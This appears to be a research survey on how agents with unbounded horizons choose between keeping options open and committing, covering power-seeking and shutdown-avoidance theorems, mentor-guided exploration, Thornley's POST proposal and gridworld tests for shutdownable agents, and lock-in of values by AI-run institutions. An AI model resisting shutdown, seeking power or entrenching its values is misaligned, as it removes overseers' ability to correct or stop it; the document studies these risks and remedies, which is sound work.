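More reward functions favour going right than going left. If a reward function makes the left better, swapping the rewards of the left-hand states with those of their counterparts on the right makes the right better, because the agent can then do on the right everything it could do on the left, for the same rewards. Each reward function that favours the left has a different partner, so at least as many favour the right. Some reward functions also favour the right without being the partner of one that favours the left. For example, if B and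 D have a reward of 1 and all other states 0, the swap changes nothing, and the right is better because the agent can stay at D.

In the paper, an option is better for "most" reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many ways of redistributing its rewards among the states favour that option as favour the alternative. "Most" can therefore mean exactly half, though the theorems also state when the reverse claim, that the alternative is better for most reward functions, fails.

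The main theorem concerns average reward. Suppose an agent can reach two sets of recurrent state distributions, and exchanging some states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one. Suppose also that neither set shares states with any other long-run option that is uniquely best for some rewards. Then, for most reward functions, policies with the best average reward tend to end up in the larger set. As a corollary, if there are at least two states where the agent could stay forever, these policies tend not to end up in any particular one of them.

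Designers often represent shutdown as a state that the agent cannot leave, so the corollary implies that average-optimal policies tend to avoid it. In the small graph, with independent rewards between 0 and 1, the best average is on the right in 47% of cases, on the left in 29% and at the dead end in 24%. The dead end's share shrinks as the number of alternatives grows. If an agent can reach any of 1,000 states and stay there, and all their rewards differ, only one in 1,000 redistributions of those rewards makes the shutdown state the best.

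The theorem allows the agent to take any finite time to get there, because a finite delay doesn't change the average. Turner and colleagues also prove a version for every discount factor, including the limit in which the best policies are Blackwell optimal. That version requires a copy of the whole set of visit distributions with the same delays, and such a copy is much harder to find in a realistic environment.

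Seeking POWER is not always optimal, either. In another of the paper's examples, one move leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3, but the second move is optimal in two thirds of cases. The first state gives access to more long-run options, but visiting it is a detour for most rewards.

### Moving, then staying

These results suggest that the agent first avoids dead ends and moves towards a part of the environment with many possible final cycles, then picks one cycle and stays in it.

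An agent in these theorems knows its rewards from the start and heads for the cycle it likes best, which for some rewards is the dead end. The tendency to keep options open appears only when we count across many goals, so the first phase shouldn't be read as a preference for freedom. In the settle-or-study illustration, by contrast, a single agent has its own reason to wait.

The second phase follows partly from the model. In an MDP with n states and deterministic transitions, an agent must revisit a state within n steps. If its policy is stationary and does not randomise, it takes the same action there each time, so it repeats the same cycle forever. If transitions are random, the agent ends up in a recurrent class, a set of states that it keeps revisiting and never leaves under that policy.

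Such a cycle can be too long to count as stasis in practice. A machine with 100 bits of memory has 2¹⁰⁰ states, and at a billion steps per second it could run for about 40 trillion years before repeating a state. Designers should be concerned with whether the criterion favours a short cycle.

Average reward can favour a very short cycle. Alternating between C and D earns the average of their rewards, which is never more than the larger one, so alternating is never uniquely best. The same holds under discounting. An agent that can stay in its best state has no reason to do anything else, because a state's reward in the model is the same on the millionth visit as on the first. A designer who wants variety has to build it into the rewards, for instance by including recent history in the state and lowering the reward for repetition.

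An agent that stays at C could still move to D, so it is not yet locked in, but it no longer has any use for that option. Under overtaking and Blackwell optimality, it would accept a one-off reward of 0.001 to remove the path to D. Under the long-run average, it would be indifferent to the offer. It might also want to protect its values from drift so that it would never want to leave.

### Do the theorems apply to trained agents?

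Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their agents act optimally in a finite MDP and can see its state, whereas most real tasks are only partly observable and learned policies are rarely optimal. They also note that their count gives every redistribution of rewards equal weight, although designers try to choose good ones, and that their theorems do not prove that superintelligent agents would seek power.

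Turner has since become more critical. In a May 2023 note on *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a forum post about this work, Turner says the post's narrow technical claims are correct but calls it "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do. Training uses rewards to adjust an agent's behaviour, and the resulting agent may not aim at reward.

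In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) do not assume that policies are optimal. They call a decision procedure retargetable if changing its parameters can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. This property is enough to produce power-seeking tendencies, and many different kinds of procedures have it, including some that learn by interacting with their environment.

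*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) considers an agent that may be shut down in a situation it did not meet in training. Swapping the rewards of the shutdown state and a state the agent can keep revisiting would not change the rewards it received in training, so the training data are consistent with both versions. The paper argues that shutdown is usually the worse option, because the agent collects the shutdown state's reward once and the other state's reward repeatedly.

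This differs from the small graph, where the dead end gives its reward at every step forever. If shutdown gives only a single reward, its long-run average reward, or gain, is 0, so an agent that maximises gain prefers shutdown only if every alternative has a negative gain. A modeller can therefore make shutdown look moderately or extremely unattractive through the choice of rewards, before choosing any criterion.

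Two philosophical papers question what follows even if the theorems apply. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that agents may not pursue power even if it is useful for many goals, because they have several goals and may refuse to sacrifice some of them to gain it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but notes that the claim predicts nothing when an agent's options cannot be ranked by how much power they bring, which is often the case. The claim is more likely to be predictive if agents get a chance at absolute or near-absolute power.

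The first objection is weaker against an agent that really maximises a long-run average. Its reward already includes its other goals, and temporarily sacrificing any of them does not lower that average.

### Learning where some mistakes are permanent

The choice between settling and studying is harder for an agent that does not know its environment, because studying may be irreversible. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy 2019) gives a minimal example with two environments. In the first, action a brings a reward of 1 at every step, while action b leads to a trap where all later rewards are 0. In the second, the two actions are exchanged. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can find out only by acting, and its first action may put it in the trap. If it chooses at random, its expected long-run average reward is 1/2 in both environments, and no algorithm can guarantee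 more in both.

Much of learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from every mistake. Another approach judges the agent only from its current position. Lattimore and Hutter call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the gap between its discounted value and the best value still available to it shrinks to zero with probability 1. By this standard, an agent in a trap is performing optimally, because nothing it could do would be better.

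Asymptotic optimality can be dangerous despite seeming lenient. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that it forces an agent to try everything, assuming that the true environment offers no way of getting nearly maximal rewards forever.

1. Suppose the agent keeps having the opportunity to follow some course of action, but tries it only nine times and then never again.
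2. There is another computable environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the tenth try, and then pays the maximum reward forever.
3. The agent never makes the tenth try, so it cannot tell the two environments apart and acts the same way in both. In the second one it keeps passing up the maximum reward, and its shortfall never shrinks to zero.
4. The agent is therefore not asymptotically optimal. To be so, it must try every computable course of action infinitely often, as long as the opportunity keeps recurring.

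One of those courses of action may destroy the agent. If each try has at least a 0.1% chance of doing so, the chance of surviving 10,000 tries is below 1 in 20,000, and the chance of surviving infinitely many is zero. The agent can escape this only if it stops getting opportunities to try. Cohen and colleagues call the agent incapacitated when that happens, reasoning that a capable agent in the real world can normally find a way to destroy itself. They acknowledge that the word fits a person or an autopilot better than a chess program.

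A weaker standard, which requires only that the average shortfall shrink to zero, leads to nearly the same result. The agent is either destroyed or no longer has regular opportunities to destroy itself.

An agent that simply maximises its expected discounted reward can avoid this, because at some point it stops exploring. In an example from the same paper, one action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that it always gives 0. With γ = 0.9, the agent should try the second action at the first step, because doing so is worth at least 0.5875 per step, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will always give 0 rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most 0.455 per step, so the agent never tries it again.

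More patient agents give up later or not at all. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward can try the second action at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, and so on without lowering that average, and will find the better reward if it ever appears. This is sensible when a failed try loses half a unit of reward. But if each try also had some fixed chance of destroying the agent that the agent's model left out, repeated tries would almost surely destroy it.

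It seems to be unsettled whether any agent with an unbounded horizon, such as one with quadratic weights, can satisfy the stronger standard. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) constructs an agent that satisfies it in every computable environment if its horizon is bounded, but leaves the unbounded case open.

### Leaving exploration to someone who knows better

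The agent needs some prior knowledge of what is dangerous, and both papers propose to get it from a person or another trusted system.

Cohen and colleagues design an agent called Mentee that leaves all exploration to a mentor. It either takes the action it currently thinks best or lets the mentor act, and it is more likely to defer when it expects to learn a lot. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers falls to zero. This result requires a bounded horizon and does not establish whether Mentee can do better than the mentor. Safety also depends entirely on the mentor, who must not explore recklessly.

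Kosoy gets closer to the best possible performance by assuming more. She assumes that the adviser never takes an action that lowers the best achievable long-run average, and has at least a small fixed probability of taking a Blackwell optimal action. The agent considers a finite list of possible environments. At each step it acts alone only if confident that the action is safe, and otherwise lets the adviser act.

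The agent's loss per step, compared with an agent that knew the environment, then shrinks roughly like the fourth root of 1 − γ. The number of times it asks for help grows like the fourth root of 1/(1 − γ). An agent that looks 10,000 times further ahead thus makes about ten times as many requests for help and loses about a tenth as much per step.

The algorithm must be given γ in advance, and γ must be above the Blackwell threshold of every environment on the list. The result therefore covers very patient agents, but not agents that maximise the long-run average itself. The assumption about the adviser is also hard to satisfy over a long future, because the adviser must recognise every permanent mistake before making it.

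### No preference about how long to run

Turner and colleagues' results imply that agents with many different goals have a reason to avoid shutdown. Changing the goal may not help much, so Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes to remove the comparison between short and long runs altogether. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. Under *preferences only between same-length trajectories*, or POST,

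- the agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, and
- it has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

Thornley defines preference by behaviour. The agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses that option, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. This lack of preference is not a tie, because no improvement to the longer trajectory, however large, creates a preference for it. Overtaking also leaves two alternating streams unranked, but a large enough improvement to one of them would rank it higher.

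In practice an agent chooses between actions that make different lengths more or less likely. Thornley's example is an agent that cares only about paperclips and can allow or resist shutdown. It loses one paperclip by resisting.

| Option | Shutdown after 1 step | Paperclips in that case | Shutdown after 2 steps | Paperclips in that case | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% | 1 | 10% | 3 | 1.2 |
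| Resist | 10% | 0 | 90% | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown, even though, for any given length of time it runs, it would make one more paperclip by allowing shutdown. Thornley also assumes that an agent with no preference between some outcomes will not give anything up to make one of them more likely, much as someone who likes two flavours of ice cream equally would not bribe the seller to get one of them. An agent that prefers more paperclips only when comparing outcomes of the same length therefore allows shutdown. The same reasoning applies whenever resisting uses resources that the agent could have spent on its goals, which Thornley thinks is nearly always the case.

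With some further assumptions, the agent maximises expected utility as if it could not affect when shutdown happens. The designer can weight each possible lifetime so that the agent acts as if shutdown dates followed any chosen distribution. With geometric weights, it resembles the discounting agent that would not give up one step's reward to halve its risk of ending. The designer intends this indifference, which was a flaw in the discounting agent.

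In the settle-or-study illustration, settling at once is better for runs shorter than 8,100 steps, and studying first is better for longer ones. POST alone does not determine which the agent should do, so its choice depends on how much weight the designer gives to long runs.

An agent that satisfies POST also needs an infinite-horizon criterion. Thornley counts "the shutdown signal never arrives" as one more possible length, and the agent must compare infinite reward streams of that length. If it compares them by their running totals, a permanent difference of 0.01 per step outweighs any finite loss at the other lengths, so fanaticism returns. A discounted sum or a long-run average would keep the value finite.

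The first of two main drawbacks Thornley discusses is recklessness. Suppose an agent can earn $1 by working, with a 1% chance of being shut down afterwards, or steal $2, with a 99% chance of being shut down afterwards. If it survives, it earns another $100 either way. The agent steals, because for each length of time it might run, stealing brings $1 more than working. Thornley replies that we can shut such an agent down and retrain it to care about not stealing.

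The second drawback is that the agent may arrange in advance for its shutdown to depend on a chance event. For example, before a coin toss that will determine its later earnings, it may build a robot that protects it from shutdown only if the toss goes well. A larger share of long runs then follow a good result, which makes long runs look better on average. Once the agent has seen the result, it no longer has a reason to resist shutdown, so the problem arises only if it can bind itself beforehand. Thornley expects that what it would have to give up to do so will deter it in most cases.

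### Gridworld experiments

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) tested whether training can produce this lack of preference. Their agents move around a small grid and collect coins. In the main example, a run ends after four steps unless the agent moves onto a button that adds four more. The best coin within reach is worth 2 on a short run and 3 on a long one.

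An ordinary agent gets a reward equal to the value of each coin. The new method divides that value by the most the agent could have collected on a run of that length, and it lowers the reward for lengths the agent has already chosen often in the current group of 64 runs. On the second run of a group, for example, the method multiplies the reward by 0.95 if the agent repeats its first length and by 1.05 if it switches. The agent can't tell which run it is on, so it can't alternate between lengths. Its best strategy is to choose the length at random and then collect as many coins as possible.

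Thornley and colleagues trained ten agents with each reward for 131,072 runs and measured their neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 1 if it chooses both lengths equally often and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the expected share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose.

| Reward | Neutrality | Usefulness |
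|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.199 | 0.936 |
| New method | 0.9945 | 0.900 |

The ordinary agents nearly always pressed the button, while the others pressed it about half the time and learned to collect coins about as quickly. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports that Cullen and colleagues got near-optimal neutrality and usefulness with deep reinforcement learning, also in gridworlds.

The experiments show that the training method works in a very simple setting. They do not test whether agents that choose run lengths at random will also not resist shutdown, because the agents had no opportunity to give anything up for a better chance of a longer run. That inference still depends on Thornley's argument about how competent agents would behave.

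Very long runs may also make the method harder to apply. It divides what an agent collects by the most it could have collected on a run of that length, so a designer has to know the maximum for every length. In a further test without this division, one length offered a coin worth 1 and the other a coin worth between 0.01 and 100. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 when the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. At a neutrality of 0.5, the agent chooses one length about 11% of the time and the other about 89%. But an agent that could run for 10 steps or for 10,000 might collect a thousand times as much on the longer run. The designer would then need a fairly good estimate of the maximum for each length, or a stronger penalty for repeating a length.

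## Locking in values and institutions

An arrangement that stays open to change can get worse, unlike the agent's prospects in the settle-or-study illustration, which could only improve while it waited. Voters may hand power to a tyrant, rivals may capture an institution, and an agent's values may drift. A patient agent may therefore accept some loss to make its values or institutions unchangeable.

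### An illustration: lock now or stay open

Suppose an open arrangement, such as a constitution that people can amend, gives a reward of 1 per step. At each step it has a 0.0001 chance of falling into a state that gives 0 forever. At any time before that, the agent can lock the arrangement, which removes the risk but permanently lowers the reward to 0.95 per step.

If the agent delays locking by one step, it gains 0.05 now but takes a 0.0001 chance of losing 0.95 in all later steps, an expected loss of 0.000095 for each of those steps. The later steps have a total weight of γ/(1 − γ), so waiting is better only if that weight is below 0.05/0.000095, or about 526. A discounting agent therefore locks only if γ is above about 0.998. The comparison is the same at every step, so the agent locks immediately or never. At the threshold, its effective horizon is only about 365 steps, although the open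 arrangement lasts 10,000 steps on average.

The other three criteria favour locking at once. The open arrangement almost surely falls eventually, so its gain is 0, compared with 0.95 for the locked one. The open arrangement's expected running total never exceeds 10,000, and the locked arrangement's total overtakes it after about 1,035 steps. Locking is also Blackwell optimal. The long-run average usually ignores delay, but here it gives a reason to lock early, because the open arrangement might fall before it is locked.

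These verdicts hold for any positive risk and any cost below the whole reward. If locking left only 0.001 per step, it would still overtake the open arrangement after about ten million steps. A discounting agent has a limit:

| Discount factor γ | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.9999 | 0.99999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest share of its reward the agent would give up to lock | 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |

An agent with Hutter's quadratic weights stays open for its first 526 steps and then locks, as it planned from the start.

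### If the loss can be repaired

Now suppose the fallen state recovers with a chance of 0.01 per step. A fall then lasts 100 steps on average, and the open arrangement spends 0.01/0.0101 of its time, or about 99%, in the good state. Its gain is about 0.99, above 0.95, so staying open is now better under all three undiscounted criteria. It is also better under discounting at every γ.

The general condition is simple. Let r be the chance of recovery per step and ρ = (1 − γ)/γ the interest rate. At these costs and risks, a discounting agent locks only if

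ρ + r < 0.0001 × 0.95/0.05 = 0.0019.

Impatience and the chance of recovery enter the condition in the same way, so the agent has an incentive to lock only when it is patient and losses are hard to undo. If it could raise the chance of recovery above 0.0019, it would have no reason to lock, even if falls remained as frequent.

But an undiscounted agent should leave the arrangement open only if it is certain that every loss is reparable. If one fall in a thousand is permanent, the open arrangement's reward eventually drops to 0 and stays there. Its gain is therefore 0, and the agent will lock as long as locking preserves any of the reward. With the same risk, a discounting agent would give up 5% of the reward to lock only if its γ were above about 0.999998.

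*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how a whole society could suffer a fall of this kind. As AI replaces human labour and decision-making, states, economies and cultures depend less on people and have less reason to serve them. Companies that profit from the change can use their wealth to influence policy and public opinion in its favour. Human influence might then shrink until the loss is effectively irreversible, even if no AI systems coordinate to seize power. On this account, the chance of recovery falls as people lose the influence they would need to reverse the loss.

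### Whose values judge the change?

The illustration assumes that the change is a loss. Suppose instead that the agent's own values change, and it then pursues a goal worth 1.5 per step by its new values but 0 by its old ones. A patient agent should have locked according to its old values, but was right to stay open according to its new ones. An MDP has a single reward function, so whoever writes that function has already decided which values count.

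The agent may also be unsure about its current values. Suppose that a change to them is an improvement with probability p, worth 1.5 per step by the standards the agent would accept after careful reflection, and otherwise a corruption worth 0. If the first change is final, staying open has a gain of 1.5p, so an agent that maximises its long-run average stays open only if p is above about 0.63. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the agent stays open whatever p is, because the change will probably come too late to matter much.

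A third option is to lock in a procedure for changing values. With p = 0.5, staying open without one has a gain of 0.75, so locking in values at 0.95 is better. But suppose the procedure is a filter that blocks 90% of corruptions and allows every improvement. Ten in eleven of the remaining changes are then improvements, and the gain rises to about 1.36, minus any value lost by running the filter.

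Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-In*, consider how an institution run by AI could tell learning from drift. The full version, Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), describes three warning signs:

- The better-informed system wants something that plainly contradicts clearly stated original values.
- A less-informed copy, given an accurate summary of the new reasoning, is confident that it breaks a rule the copy never wanted broken.
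- Copies reach different conclusions when they hear the same arguments in a different order.

The first two tests use the earlier values as the final standard, so they could also block an improvement that the earlier system could not recognise. The third is fairer, but copies may agree with each other and still be wrong.

No test of this kind has general support. In a forum comment, Wei Dai points out that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. Dai thinks a solution may need a breakthrough in metaphilosophy (the study of how to do philosophy) that everyone finds convincing.

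Individuals may face the same choice. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* suggests that people may one day be able to edit their own beliefs and preferences precisely. A believer could then make their faith immune to all future evidence, perhaps to prove loyalty or because of social pressure. This might be sensible by the believer's present values, which is a reason not to treat present values as the only standard.

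### Could anyone build such a lock?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it feasible to lock in a wide variety of goals for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Their argument has three parts.

**Preserving the goal.** Written rules leave new cases open, but an institution could store whole minds, either AI systems or emulations of human brains, and ask them about each new case. Digital error correction would keep the stored copies accurate. Suppose 21 copies of a record each have an independent 1% chance of damage in a year, and the institution restores all of them each year to match the majority. The chance that most copies are damaged in the same year is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷, or about 1 in 30,000 over a trillion years. A meteor could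 destroy many neighbouring copies at once, so the institution would also have to spread them widely.

The institution needs AI systems that pursue the goal faithfully. Finnveden and colleagues expect this to be easier than the usual alignment problem because human-level systems would be enough, a dominant institution could ban cheaper but less reliable rivals, and an approximate match to the founders' values might satisfy them. The systems' values might still shift as the systems learned about the world. To prevent this, the institution could restart an original copy for important decisions, reset other systems often, and have copies that had learned less supervise those that had learned more. If an argument kept destabilizing its systems' values, the institution could keep them from encountering it. In the extreme case, it could halt progress in philosophy and technology.

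**Preventing disruption.** This part assumes that the institution starts with uncontested military and economic dominance. Few natural disasters are global. Large impacts and eruptions are dangerous mainly because their dust blocks sunlight for years, and an AI civilisation with other energy sources could survive that. Loyal AI systems could outnumber everyone else and watch for attempts to build weapons of mass destruction, form a rival power or leave for space. To outlast the Earth, the institution would have to spread to other planets.

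Finnveden and colleagues call the first and third parts solid and the second less certain. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they cannot rule out every source of drift. They are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, since it could do so by stagnating completely. Leaving aside encounters with aliens, they think it is more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, and they think the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%.

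They do not claim that such an institution is likely, or that it would be feasible as soon as AGI exists. They allow that the future may depend little on what happens now, because most people might reach similar values after enough thought, or might refuse to build anything they could not later change. They also leave open whether extreme stability would take great effort, since it might arise by default once people stopped ageing, technology stopped advancing and AI systems could pursue any goal equally well.

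If the supply of usable energy eventually runs out, even after a trillion years, and ends every arrangement, then all arrangements have a long-run average of 0. The average then gives no reason to lock anything, but overtaking still does. If the lock in the illustration can also fail permanently, its expected total is 0.95 divided by its chance of failure per step. Locking is better when that chance is below 0.000095, so the lock only has to reduce the risk by a little over 5%.

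### Doubts about permanence

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of a book by the philosopher William MacAskill, the economist Robin Hanson disputes an earlier step in the argument, that immortality produces stable values. He argues that firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. Software can also last indefinitely, but it "consistently rots". Hanson also doubts that one power will take over the world with AI, and expects even a dominant civilisation to meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years.

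The resets and supervision that Finnveden and colleagues describe answer part of this objection, because firms, unlike AI systems, cannot restore their founders' minds from a backup. They help less with software rot, which often happens because the surrounding systems change while the program stays the same. An institution could prevent this by keeping its surroundings from changing too, but the result would be stasis.

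Forethought describes two ways lock-in could happen without a single world power. Countries could sign treaties that AI systems enforce on both sides. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that whoever first settled a star system could hold it indefinitely.

A regime also wouldn't need perfect lock-in at the start. MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for the process in which each period of secure power gives a regime time to secure a longer one. In Forethought's example, a world government secures 10 years of power, uses them to secure 20 more, then 40, doubling each time. If each stage has a 10% chance of failure, the regime has about a 17% chance of lasting 17 stages, or 1.3 million years. If the chance of failure also halves at every stage, the regime has an 81% chance of never falling. The hazard rate falls as the regime ages, so its early record would be a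 poor guide to how long it could last.

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. The estimate is a personal judgement and does not come from a model.

### Reasons to stay reversible

The simplest reason to avoid a permanent commitment is that it may be mistaken. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that people can never specify everything they want, so locking in values also locks in today's omissions. For example, a system built in 2026 might give too little weight to digital minds. Even if people recognised the mistake by 2050, the system could be too entrenched to change. For a patient agent, such a mistake is an irrecoverable fall, so the illustration's reasoning in favour of lock-in also counts against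 locking in the wrong thing.

As a remedy, MacAskill proposes a long reflection, a period of perhaps many centuries in which a secure civilisation works out what is worth doing before it does anything irreversible. Forethought has a related idea, viatopia, which is a state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. It compares such a society to a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life but gets a good education.

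The case for a long reflection depends on very little discounting. If the reflection takes 500 years and reduces each year's reward by a tenth during that time, then at a discount rate of 1% a year it is worthwhile only if it makes the future afterwards more than 15 times as good. Under the long-run average or overtaking criterion, any permanent improvement is enough to justify it.

Some arguments for keeping options open apply even to much less patient agents. LawAI's *Radical Optionality* (2026) applies the idea to government policy on AI. It assumes that transformative AI is a real possibility within about fifteen years, that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, and that nobody yet knows how best to govern it. If useful evidence will arrive within a few years, even an agent with a fairly high discount rate may gain by waiting for it.

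Option value also depends on who will hold the options. A common argument for preventing human extinction is that extinction is irreversible, while a surviving civilisation could still choose to end itself if its future looked bad. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a forum post, replies that people in the worst futures would probably lack the power or the will to end their civilisation.

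For example, suppose the future has a 60% chance of being worth +1 and a 40% chance of being worth −1. If people would stop in every bad case, for a value of 0, the option to stop raises the expected value from 0.2 to 0.6. If they would stop in only one bad case in ten, the expected value rises only to 0.24. A commenter on the post adds that option value is most convincing when one's own options stay open. If an AI system's goal were to fill the universe with paperclips, its pausing to consider their colour would not reassure us.

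The argument therefore does not depend on a particular infinite-horizon criterion, but it assumes that later decision-makers will judge outcomes in ways that current decision-makers would find acceptable.

### Reasons to make some things permanent

A society may not be able to stay open forever. Finnveden and colleagues point out that if it has a fixed chance each year of entering some stable state, it will eventually enter one. At 0.1% a year, the probability is 63% after 1,000 years and over 99.99% after 10,000. The long-run average then depends only on which stable states the society might end up in. An agent that maximises this average has a reason to keep the society open only if doing so leads to better stable states.

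Many groups would agree that some catastrophes, such as the use of weapons that could destroy civilisation, must not happen even once. This agreement is a reason to lock in limited protections against them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it may be good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. MacAskill uses the term "lock-in paradox" for the problem that preventing a thorough lock-in of values requires locking in some institutions and ideas.

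Competition may be another reason for permanent rules. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, considers whether good values are inherently at a disadvantage against rivals he calls "locust-like". If they are, having no permanent rules could let whichever values spread best dominate the future. But Hanson warns that a central power strong enough to restrain competition, or to protect a long reflection, could itself cause the lock-in that MacAskill fears.

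Anyone can also use the case for protection, whatever their values. Forethought notes that failing to lock in one's values can look morally reckless, since a fascist regime might take over later. A fascist could say the same about liberal democracy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that AI supporters, unlike human ones, could be permanently loyal, which would help any regime, good or bad, to persist. In the illustration, protection is the best choice for anyone who is patient, judges the future by their present values and thinks a loss of power would be permanent.

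How strongly an agent wants stability also depends on how it values resources. A rich society for which extra resources matter less and less can secure stability without giving up much that it wants. Finnveden and colleagues argue that stability is a "critical purchase" for agents whose values have no such diminishing returns and no discount rate, because most of what those agents care about lies in the distant use of resources in space.

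Such an agent would want more than protection against extinction. In *Beyond existential risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) reject Bostrom's principle that anyone who wants to improve the long-term future should focus overwhelmingly on reducing existential risk. They argue that the principle treats most futures as either nearly worthless or nearly the best possible, and that it also matters which values, institutions and distribution of power become locked in. In the illustration, an agent that maximises its long-run average loses about as much by locking in 0.60 instead of 0.95 as it would from a 37% chance of falling from 0.95 to 0.

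A different argument for early commitment relies on uncertainty about who will win. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a case in which the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining decisive power through AI. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1, or they could agree in advance to take 5,000 each. If each side values resources logarithmically, so that every doubling is worth the same, the gamble is only as good as a guaranteed 100 units, and both prefer the deal. A side whose chance of winning rises above about 92% would refuse an even split, so the two sides have to agree before they know much about the outcome.

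This argument works only if the agent is risk-averse, and it then works at any discount rate if all the resources arrive at the same time. Maximising the long-run average does not make an agent risk-averse. An agent that maximises expected resources per step expects 5,000.5 from the gamble and 5,000 from the deal, so it would choose the gamble.

The main worry about early deals is that people will make them before they understand what they are giving up. In the 1990s, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth, and most sold them almost immediately for very little. Forethought distinguishes such mistakes from ordinary regret, since someone who loses a fair bet may still have been right to make it. It suggests capping the share of their future resources that people can commit, perhaps at 10%, and including clauses that cancel a deal if a trusted AI system later judges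 that it was unwise when they made it.

Deals between great powers could also have expiry dates. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would be. An expiry date gives the parties a chance to recover from a bad agreement, so a patient agent has less reason to fear one. But it also weakens the protection the agreement offers, because the side that is stronger when it expires can demand better terms, and both sides may race to become stronger before then.
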